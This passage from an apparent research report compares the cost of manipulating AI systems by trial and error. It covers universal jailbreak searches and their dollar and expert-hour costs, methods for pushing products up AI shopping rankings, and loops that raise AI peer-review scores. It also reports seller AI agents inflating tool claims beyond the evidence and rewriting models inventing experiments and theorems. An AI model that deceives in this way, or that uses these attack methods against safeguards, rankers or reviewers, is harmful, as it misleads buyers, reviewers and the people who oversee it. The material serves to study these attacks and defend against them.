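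The scoring probably misses some universal jailbreaks, especially in biology. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels, it missed 33% of the harmful biology answers, versus 11% in cyber. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be scored as working on about 67%, below the pass mark. The misses presumably cluster among borderline answers, though, since the same judge passed ten of the expert's biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

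Filters blocked at least 97% of the unaltered biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model generated anything, but fewer than 3% of the unaltered requests in any other domain.

### The average cost and the cost of the first

The $58 is the API bill for the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies the whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it, so the paper's appendix estimates the cost of finding the first one.

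The estimate assumes an attacker who works through the combinations in random order. They try each one on 8 requests and discard it if it works on fewer than half. Otherwise they test it on 103 requests in all, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with reasonable confidence. They stop at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

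c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R

where c is the average price of one attempt and s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, so the square bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and rises as they become more alike.

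| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Using a quick test on 8 requests to drop weak candidates early cuts the cost by a factor of five to eleven.

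Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average cost and its most expensive by this estimate, leaving aside biology. This is probably because many of its cyber jailbreaks resemble each other or only just reach 75%, and the estimate discounts both kinds. The discount for resemblance is debatable, because someone drawing at random from this pool will find a first success equally soon whether or not the successes are alike. Resemblance matters more if the attacker's own collection lacks what the successful jailbreaks have in common, or if the provider disables them all by fixing the one weakness they share.

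The $14,000 figure comes from a search that found no successes. W is then zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team sets W to 3. A search that should turn up three successes on average has only a 5% chance of turning up none, and the same reasoning gave the limit on p for the email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. Setting W to 3 gives $14,200, which depends heavily on how much FAR.AI searched. By the formula, a search of ten times as many combinations that also found nothing would have given a figure ten times as high.

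Oddly, Timm and colleagues also give the same figure, $14,200, for an attacker who uses the quick test and for one who doesn't. The quick test ought to help most against a well-defended model, where nearly every combination fails it and so takes 8 attempts instead of 103. The cost with the test should therefore be about a thirteenth of the cost without it, or roughly $1,100. Unless the calculation includes a step that the appendix doesn't describe, the headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is too strong. The ranking of the models still holds, because it depends on the counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0.

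### What the expert added

The raw counts understate the expert's contribution, because the expert's list was half as long as the random one. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker would need to try about 16 random combinations on Grok, or 56 on Gemini, to find a universal one, but usually only one or two from the expert's list.

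The expert had to spread the choices evenly over the 23 blocks that carry the request, but could choose what to add to them, and mostly picked from a small set of additions with a good track record. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, described the skill as partly common sense, such as combining different tricks rather than doubling up on the same one. Gleave added that some techniques are perhaps 20% more effective than others of their kind, and that three such choices add up. If the gains multiply, three of them make an attack about 1.7 times as effective.

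The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, but they didn't reveal new weaknesses. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of the expert and random lists had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert mostly did better where random search already worked. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's 500 combinations did no better than the 1,000 random ones.

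### A search that ignores refusals

The team fixed both lists in advance, ran all 1,500 combinations, and kept the ones that passed. The leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence of how an attacker would fare by reading a refusal, working out what triggered it, and rewriting the message.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Gleave likewise told Cognitive Revolution that adaptive attacks are potentially "a lot more powerful", but also a lot more expensive in API fees. In his experience, a persistent expert with good resources can find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in on the order of weeks.

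Someone who needs only a single answer may spend less. In the laboratory comparison by He and colleagues, an adaptive method needed fewer than ten target calls per success on GPT-5. A universal jailbreak is a much harder goal, and the models FAR.AI tested are newer. An attacker may also learn less from failed attempts on those models. Filters stopped every unaltered request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything, so the attacker would have learned only that something had blocked the request.

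### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has staff pose as attackers, adapting their methods as they go, and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

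The team needed only 10 minutes for the first model because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took 7 hours because the team had to invent a new attack. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent devising the public attack, so part of the 40-fold increase is the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. The increase is still a real gain in security, because a novice can look up a public attack too, and AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer than 7 hours on the second model.

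In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Developers have concentrated their defenses on a narrow set of requests, so a single time for a model can be badly misleading.

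More capable models have not automatically been more resistant to attack. In data from a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

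In April 2026 the Institute tested GPT-5.5, this time on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that developing a universal jailbreak took six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

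About two months later, in the week of June 29, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran their fixed combinations against the same model, GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the vulnerability by then. It's also quite possible that an expert who adapts could still have jailbroken the model even though a fixed list could not, as Gleave's caveat would suggest. The two results can't show which explanation is right, but they are a good reason not to treat zero finds on the leaderboard as evidence that a model resists trial and error.

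### What dollars and hours leave out

To compare the two measures in dollars, suppose an expert costs $100 an hour. The 10-minute jailbreak then cost about $17, the 7-hour one about $700 and the one for GPT-5.5 about $600, plus API fees. All of these are far below $14,200, so that figure must be the cost of one rather unintelligent way of searching, not what a skilled attacker would have to pay.

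FAR.AI's prices also leave out skill. They apply to an attacker who already has the organisation's toolkit, including the 67 building blocks and the judges that decide what worked. They don't include the experience that raised the hit rate on Grok from 6% to 77% and greatly reduced the API fees for each find. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

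Counting expert hours has the opposite problem, because it leaves out automated work. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. A single chip would need about 80 years to do that much work, yet it might add only a few days to a count of expert hours. Few attackers could run a search that large, but a much smaller one could still replace much of an expert's time. The model would then look easier to break when measured in expert hours, even though the work had only moved from a person to a computer.

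The Institute's times also come from a small number of cases. Each describes how long one skilled team took to find one attack, so we can't tell how much luck was involved or how long another team would have needed. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". FAR.AI's measure is better in this respect, since anyone with the toolkit could repeat the search and should get similar counts, but that search is the wrong experiment for studying adaptive attackers. The expert hours are more relevant evidence of how much effort trial and error takes, even though they are less precise.

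Neither measure shows how much the attacker gains. FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and on topic but not that they were correct, and AISI warns that an answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a novice. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and its ease of use. The proposal is based on the severity scores that security engineers give to software flaws. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that one developer may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another says that fixing it isn't on the roadmap. A shared scale would help with this problem.

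These prices are also dated, because the leaderboard launched with the flagship models of July 2026 and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. Gray Swan tests the newer models but doesn't estimate the price of breaking them. Gemini 4 Neon's one-attempt break rate was 6.2% for biological weapons, slightly above the 5.7% for chemical ones. Gray Swan's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so these rates aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's results, but they don't show the large advantage in biology that FAR.AI found for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

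### The cheapest capable model

An attacker refused by one model can try another. For this reason, FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends largely on the weakest leading models within reach. More exactly, the price of getting help with a harmful task is the lowest price among the models that can do it. If Grok 4.5 can do the task, and the task is outside biology, someone with FAR.AI's toolkit would pay at most a few hundred dollars, and making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that price.

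For many tasks the price is probably lower still. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. DeepSeek also publishes the model's weights, so people can run it on their own machines, where no provider monitors or filters their use. According to Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

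The argument covers only models that are able to do the task. If the best-defended model is the only one that can, its safeguards determine the cost, however weak the others are. This matters in practice because open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

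Strong safeguards on the leading models therefore delay attackers. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but attackers can't yet get it cheaply. During that period, software companies can find and fix flaws, and governments can prepare. By the Institute's figures, the buffer for cyberattacks lasts about half a year at most and has been shrinking. It also disappears if any developer releases a frontier model with weak safeguards.

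A jailbreak might reduce a model's abilities, which would make a cheap break of a capable model less valuable than it seems. Gleave described two studies of this to Cognitive Revolution. In one, researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them, and accuracy fell by up to 92%. In the other, Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in recent leading models. If the newer result holds generally, an attacker who breaks the cheapest capable model gets nearly all of its abilities.

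The argument also depends on attackers continuing to look. Some will give up after a few refusals, and others will attract attention while moving between providers. A well-defended popular model may stop many impulsive people who would never find out that a competitor is easier to break, but it seems to offer little protection against an organised group.

Jailbreakers can look for the weakest model only because they don't care which one gives the answer. A seller who wants a recommendation has to influence the assistant that customers use, and an author can't choose which model reviews a paper. Sellers and authors can use a weaker model only for practice, so each operator's own defenses matter much more against them.

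## Simulated shops and search engines: the cost of a better recommendation

A shopping assistant or AI search engine usually works in two steps. A search engine retrieves a handful of products or pages. A language model then reads the shopper's question and the descriptions the sellers wrote, and writes a ranked list.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means editing one's own text so that an AI system ranks it higher or cites it more. A seller can give a model a question and a list of products, see where their own product ranks, edit its description and ask again. If the product moves from ninth to sixth, the seller has some reason to keep the last edit.

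### Where honest editing ends

Every seller writes descriptions to sell, so wanting to rank higher doesn't by itself make an edit manipulative. Researchers disagree about which edits are. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) counts benign improvements to a seller's own page as "white-hat" and adversarial text, such as planted instructions, as "black-hat". *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the white-hat label to any fixed rewriting style used without consulting the ranking model, including styles that add quotations, statistics or citations. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) classes those three edits as manipulation, along with an authoritative tone and keyword stuffing, because they fabricate or inflate. It accepts smoother prose, simpler language, rarer words and technical terms as legitimate.

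One rewriting instruction in *E-GEO* (2025) lets a model change how a listing is presented but not its facts. This seems the most natural limit, but it is hard to enforce in practice. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues told their rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, yet a faithfulness score still fell from 8.3 for unedited pages to 4.9 after rewriting. They argue that the score measures departure from the original page, so it also penalizes true additions. That is only partly convincing, since a model that has seen only the candidate pages has few ways of knowing new facts about the product.

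Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a test that is easier to apply in *Toolflation*. They count the claims in a listing that contradict the evidence the seller had about the product. All of these are researchers' working definitions, not shop rules or laws.

### Fifteen methods under one protocol

Nimase and colleagues reran fifteen GEO methods on 729 products and pages from five datasets, in lists of seven to ten. Only the target's description changed. The ranking model read each list in ten random orders, before and after the edit, and the team took the median position each time. They define rank gain as

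(position before − position after) / (length of list − 1)

so moving from last to first scores 1, and a gain of 0.1 is a little under one place in a list of ten. The table shows seven of the methods with Llama 3.1 8B as the ranking model. The averages give each dataset equal weight.

| Method | Access to the ranking model | Search per product | Rank gain | Moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
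| Tree search | queries | 74 rankings on average, 144 at most | 0.179 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining several styles | none | one helper call | 0.125 | 22% |
| Rewrite adding quotations | none | one helper call | 0.105 | 15% |
| Single persuasive addition | none | one helper call | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | weights | 2,000 steps | 0.031 | 10% |
| RAF | weights | 300 steps | 0.026 | 6% |
| STS (30 products only) | weights | 500 steps | 0.013 | 0% |

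The last three methods use the model's weights to compute which short string of text would raise the product's ranking most. They run on the attacker's own copy of the model, so they make no calls to the target. The rewrites don't use the ranking model at all.

Tree search, which here develops the additions that earn the best ranks, gained more than three times as much as a single addition by the same helper, so the feedback clearly helped. But its lead over the combined rewrite, which used no feedback, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini as the ranking model, the two were level, and no method gained more than 0.099, or about nine tenths of a place in a list of ten. Many sellers may therefore gain nearly as much from one good rewrite as from a tree search that takes 74 queries.

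If every product counts equally, tree search moved about 40% of them into first place, or one success per roughly 185 rankings. The study's calls to GPT-4o-mini averaged about 840 tokens, so 185 rankings of that size would cost a few cents.

Part of the apparent success was luck. The search scored each attempt on only two random orderings, and 61% of products reached first place by that measure. When the team tested those products on ten new orderings, 78% of them still ranked first. A seller who checks an edit only once or twice will tend to overestimate how well it works.

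### Why the weights didn't help

The attackers with the most access did worst because they didn't know the deployed prompt, meaning the instructions the shop gives its model along with the list. A weight-based method adjusts its string to make a particular output more likely after a particular input. The string's effect depends on the text around it, including the shop's instructions, the wording of the question and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If these change, the string is tuned to an input that the model never receives. RAF, for instance, tunes its string so that the model begins a list in the JSON data format, while the benchmark's prompt specifies a numbered list. Ordinary persuasive prose works through its meaning, so a change of prompt weakens it much less.

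The paper that introduced RAF, *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested it on randomly ordered lists of books, cameras and coffee machines. With Llama 3.1 8B, RAF raised products to an average position of 3.7, compared with 5.5 by chance, a gain of 1.8 places. Nimase and colleagues used the same model and a dataset from the same source, but measured a gain of about 0.2 places. Xiyang Hu co-wrote both papers, so the lower figure does not come from a rival group.

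Nimase and colleagues also took a fixed set of StealthRank texts and changed only how they scored them. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared protocol. The two methods have several differences, including the prompt format, the wording of the question and the averaging over orders, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Even so, the gap shows that published gains from different scripts are not comparable.

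Access to the weights may still help an attacker. Tree search was the only method that saw the deployed prompt during its search, so the comparison partly measures knowledge of the prompt rather than type of access. A weight-based attack tuned on the real prompt, or on many prompts, might do much better, but the benchmark didn't test one. RAF also did well on the largest dataset, with a gain of 0.18, and was weak mainly on the other four.

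### Arguments optimized for the model

The largest effects come from longer texts. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a loop called CORE. A helper drafts an argument for the product, appends it to the listing, reads the resulting ranking and revises the draft. The texts imitate either a buyer's reasoning or a customer's review. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, the more effective of these two kinds put the product in the top three 87% of the time on average, and in first place 80% of the time. Without added text, the same products never reached the top five.

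The texts also worked on models they weren't tuned on. Reviews tuned on GPT-4o put kitchen products in first place 68% of the time on Gemini 2.5 and 58% on Grok 3, compared with 84% and 79% for reviews tuned on those models. A seller could therefore tune a review on one model and keep much of the effect on another, without querying the shop's assistant.

Yu and colleagues ran the same loop with GPT-4o-mini on Amazon products and web pages, stopping when the item reached first place or after five rounds. The item finished in the top three for 57% of the 1,152 optimized texts, compared with 17% without them. The web pages make this comparison harder to interpret, because 64% of them started in the top three. Among the Amazon products, 7% started there, and the texts moved 46% of products from outside the top three into it.

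The paper's main text doesn't give the average number of queries, but the stopping rule puts bounds on it. About 44% of the items reached first place, after at least one round each, and the rest used all five rounds. At one ranking per round, the average is between 3.2 and 5 rankings per text, or about 8 to 12 for each item newly promoted into the top three.

This is far fewer than tree search needed, but the tasks differ. Yu and colleagues counted any place in the top three as a success, kept the list in one fixed order, and allowed much longer additions. The median attacked listing had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for an honest one.

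Short rewrites had almost no effect in the same setting. Nine common GEO styles put the product in the top three in 7% to 9% of cases, compared with 7% for unedited listings. Nimase and colleagues likewise found GPT-4o-mini the hardest model to steer. Puerto and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o-mini, found a significant improvement in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area.

### Catching manipulated listings

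Yu and colleagues designed SCI-Defense to detect texts of this kind. A language model rates each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices: appeals to authority, social proof (such as "everyone buys this"), urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, a rating of 0.8 or higher on any one device is enough to flag the listing. Two other checks, which take less compute, look for garbled strings and inflated relevance. Flagged listings drop to the bottom of the ranking.

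With a threshold chosen on separate data, the detector caught 90% of the reasoning texts and 96% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest listings. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had pushed an item into the top three. Most of the texts it missed were for web pages, where it caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews, apparently because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

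Even with an error rate of 1.2%, the detector could flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. Suppose a shop has a million listings and 1% of them are manipulated. The detector would flag about 9,300 manipulated listings and 11,900 honest ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large catalogue would produce many false flags, and they record a reason for each flag so that the seller can appeal. They also tried paraphrasing every listing or cutting each to 500 characters. These methods blocked a similar share of attacks, but they cost between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest items their top-three place. With the detector, only 0.6% lost theirs.

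The good results also depend on the attack. Three of the four SCI-Defense authors helped to write CORE, and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the texts, ranked the items and judged the listings. When the team shortened the texts so that the listing did not exceed the length of an honest one, the share that reached the top three fell from 51% to 17.5–19%. The detector lowered it only to 15–19%. A seller who keeps the text short thus escapes the detector but gives up most of the benefit, which still helps the shop.

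The detector missed most edits that inflated a listing without arguing for the product. It flagged 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but 13% of those with added citations, 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those with an authoritative tone. A text that listed every conceivable use for the product went undetected in 119 of 120 cases and improved the product's rank 17.5% of the time.

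Nimase and colleagues tested each filter by letting it flag 6% of honest descriptions, replacing every flagged edit with the original text, and measuring how much of the rank gain remained.

| Method | Gain with no filter | After a model judge | After a keyword filter | After both, at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama helper | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen helper | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
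| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The model judge and the keyword filter catch different things, so a shop does better with both. Even with both, tree search keeps nearly half its gain if the seller uses a different helper model. Filters for unnatural text caught only the weight-based strings, which were the weakest attacks.

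Detection thresholds also transfer poorly from one catalogue to another. A judge set to flag 5% of honest descriptions on four of the datasets flagged 43% on the fifth. No attacker in either study tuned their text against the detector. A seller who can query something like the shop's filter could add its verdict to the feedback, and we can infer little from these results about how well the filters would then work.

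### What the simulated shops leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the candidate list is fixed and always includes the edited product. A real product has to be retrieved first. Sourirajan and colleagues describe a benchmark called SAGEO Arena that adds this step, and report that edits that work in isolation often fail there. Nimase and colleagues found a possible reason when they scored the same edits with a reranker, a smaller model that rates how well each item matches the query and that search systems often use to narrow down candidates. Adding quotations raised products with every language model they tested but lowered them by 0.103 with the reranker. An edit that makes an assistant more likely to recommend a product might therefore also keep that product off the list the assistant sees.

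Position in the retrieved list can matter more than wording. When Puerto and colleagues moved a retail product to the top of the list that GPT-4o-mini reads, its place in the answer improved by 2.77 on average, compared with 0.36 for the best rewrite. CORE is an exception because its texts lifted products from the very bottom of the list, but those texts are the easiest to detect. A seller with a limited budget might do better spending it on conventional search ranking.

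None of these ranking experiments includes personalization, and Puerto and colleagues explicitly assume that the assistant knows nothing about the shopper. If shoppers who ask the same question get different lists, a seller's test account shows only one of those lists, so the seller needs more queries to learn whether an edit helps on average. CORE and tree search also tune each text for one question and one set of competitors.

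The count of 74 rankings also depends on the seller being able to submit any draft to the deployed system and see its rank at once. On a real site, the seller would have to publish each draft and wait for the shop or search engine to process it, so the trials may take weeks even if the API bill is only a few cents. Testing on a private copy of the list avoids the wait, but then the seller has to guess the deployed prompt.

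The ranking models are also old. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the newest models in these comparisons are from 2025. It is still unknown whether current flagship models are easier or harder to steer.

### When every seller optimizes

Most of these gains come at the expense of sellers who did nothing. When Puerto and colleagues increased the number of sellers using the same method from one to all ten, the average gain among those sellers shrank steadily towards zero. This is partly because ten products share ten positions and can't all move up. A seller might still feel forced to join in, because doing nothing hurts more as others optimize.

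Sourirajan and colleagues measured how competition affects a page's visibility, using lists of five web pages in which up to four rivals had already rewritten theirs. An unedited page's visibility score fell from 20.0 with no optimizing rivals to 18.0 on average across the levels of competition. When all four rivals optimized, a page rewritten in any single style scored below the 20.0 that an unedited page received when nobody optimized.

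Their own method chooses a combination from fifteen rewriting styles based on the rivals' pages. It held up better: its score fell by 11.4% between no competition and the highest level. To train it, they tried up to 50 combinations per page and collected five answers for each, up to 250 in total. The trained model needs no queries and scored 32.6 when no rivals were optimizing their pages, while a fresh search for every page scored 39.0. However, the rivals in this experiment rewrite their pages only once and never respond.

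Tang and colleagues let every seller respond to the others. The sellers are AI agents that each run one of ten real data-collection tools, and the buyers are coding agents that choose a tool from its description alone. Over nineteen rounds, each seller saw every description and how often buyers had picked each tool, and could then rewrite its own description. The only aim given to the sellers was to be selected more often. They didn't need to run test queries, because the selection counts already gave them feedback.

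All five models used as sellers came to claim more features in their tool descriptions, including features the tools mostly failed to deliver. With four of the models, the share of questions for which buyers picked a tool that could answer ended no more than seven percentage points below where it started, partly because longer lists of features helped buyers pick out the good tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half the claims in a description went beyond the evidence the seller had seen, and sellers copied the wording of popular tools. Buyers' success on the Amazon tools fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Buyers could no longer tell the descriptions apart and took the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time.

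The most capable tool was often chosen less, even where buyers did not end up worse off. Its share of choices dropped by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. The collapse is probably close to a worst case, since the products were data tools rather than consumer goods and the market had no prices, reviews or reputations to help buyers choose.

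In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returns made the inflation of claims under Gemini 3.8 Flash mild. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions and has an incentive to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues prefer that the platform publish its own records of what each tool returns next to the tool's description, so that buyers can check the claims. A shop could do something similar for a battery's capacity or a delivery time, though it would be harder to find a record that shows whether a chair is comfortable.

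## Closed-loop experiments on AI paper reviewers

Machine-learning conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably read, and language models now write some of the reviews. The AAAI conference supplied AI-generated reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detector classed 21% of 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. An author who expects an AI reviewer can test a paper on a similar model before submitting it.

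Trial and error is easier with AI reviewers than in jailbreaking because a review includes a score, which lets an author rank drafts that all fall short of acceptance. If 99 jailbreak attempts in 100 end in the same refusal, the average reply provides only about 0.08 bits of information, and the attacker can't tell which failed wording came closer to working. ICLR reviewers choose among six ratings, so a rating could provide up to 2.6 bits, but in practice it provides far less because most drafts of a paper get the same rating.

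The written part of a review also lists complaints, which suggest where to edit, and strengths, which suggest what to leave alone. Kaneko and Baldwin found that fewer queries are needed when each reply carries more information, so a search that uses whole reviews should need few queries.

### A loop of at most 27 reviews

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested this on more than 500 unpublished preprints. Three models reviewed the papers as PDFs under ICLR's official guidelines. The team's program was allowed to rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and to rephrase the descriptions of methods and results. It was not allowed to change experiments, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

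In each round, a helper model read the latest reviews, then chose and made changes to the paper's presentation. The target model wrote three new reviews, and a judge model compared them with the reviews of the original paper. The program kept the new version only if the reviews were clearly more favorable, and otherwise returned to the best version so far.

Each paper took at most 27 calls to the target, for three reviews of the original and three more in each of up to eight rounds. The judge required up to 32 calls, for three comparisons and a summary in each round, and the helper required additional calls for reading, planning and editing.

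| Reviewer | Average score before | After | Gain | Papers that gained a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. That works out to at most 36 reviews per paper that gained at least one point.

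Some of the gain may be luck, because the reported scores seem to come from the same reviews the program used to pick its best version. But repeated reviews of the same paper differed little, with an average standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points depending on the model. With that much noise, picking the best of eight equally good drafts would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

ICLR's permitted ratings are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and this uneven spacing also affects the share of papers that gained a point. A paper with three ratings of 3 gains more than a point if two of them move up one step, whereas a paper with three ratings of 5 needs all three to move up one step to gain one point. GPT-5-mini gave the highest initial scores, which may partly explain why fewer papers gained a point with it.

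### What the extra rounds buy

Yang and colleagues ran four methods on a subset of the papers. The table shows the average gain and, in brackets, the share of papers that gained at least a point.

| Method | Rounds | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite of the whole paper | 1 | 0.33 (30%) | 0.25 (28%) |
| Search over abstracts only | 8 | 0.46 (37%) | 0.27 (30%) |
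| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | 8 | 0.90 (53%) | 0.55 (42%) |
| Full loop | up to 8 | 1.53 (87%) | 1.02 (73%) |

The full loop gained 1.20 points more than the single rewrite on Sonnet 4 and 0.77 more on Sonnet 4.5, but it used up to 24 additional reviews. The single rewrite gained about 0.1 points for each of the three reviews that presumably guided it, while the full loop added only 0.03 to 0.05 points per extra review if it used all 24.

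However, an author usually wants to publish one particular paper and can't switch to an easier one, unlike a jailbreaker who would accept any forbidden answer. For that author, the extra reviews raise the chance of gaining a point from about 30% to between 73% and 87%.

With the same number of rounds and reviews as the full loop, repeated revision with fixed edits achieved a little over half the gain. The rest of the gain seems to come from using the reviews to choose the edits and from discarding rounds that made things worse.

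The judge found that praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, but criticism became harsher in 31.6%. Even among the rounds where the score rose, criticism became harsher in 15.8%. It is apparently easier to give an AI reviewer something new to praise than to get it to drop an objection.

Baumann and colleagues studied single rewrites more closely, using 60 ICLR papers, four versions of the rewriting instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across the 24 combinations, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The rewriting model received one AI review of the original paper, so an author could do the same with a single call to the target model.

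Their rewriting model had more freedom than the one in the loop, and it sometimes made things up. The team inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found an invented experiment with accuracy figures in one and a new theorem that the original didn't prove in another. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore reflect false evidence rather than better presentation.

### Searching with the score alone

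A search that ignores the written comments can also work, but it takes far more reviews. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, changed only the abstract. Kaneko gave a helper model earlier paraphrases with their scores, and the model wrote new ones intended to score higher. Each of 32 steps produced eight paraphrases, and each paraphrase received eight reviews, or 2,048 reviews per paper. That is about 76 times the maximum in the loop of Yang and colleagues, mostly because Kaneko scored 256 abstracts per paper and the loop scored at most nine versions. Kaneko also averaged eight reviews per draft instead of three.

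The papers were preprints formatted for five conferences, none of which had accepted them. Under ICLR's instructions, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the helper model and whether it saw the whole paper. Generating the same number of paraphrases without learning from their scores raised the average only to 4.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the feedback, which was only a numerical score.

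Three annotators judged that the optimized abstracts kept the original meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) also found AI reviewers highly vulnerable to superficial rephrasing of the abstract.

These gains are much larger than the 0.27 to 0.46 points that Yang and colleagues report for abstract-only search. But they gave that method 24 candidate abstracts per paper, whereas Kaneko used 256. Their comparison shows that abstract-only search does poorly with few candidates, not how the two methods would compare if each had 2,000 reviews.

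### What happens to papers nobody edits

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found a much weaker effect. They used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main conferences on language processing. About a third had been rejected. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds, scoring it from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The team then compared the final score with the initial one.

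They also scored the unedited papers ten times, as a control.

| Treatment | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new scores | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
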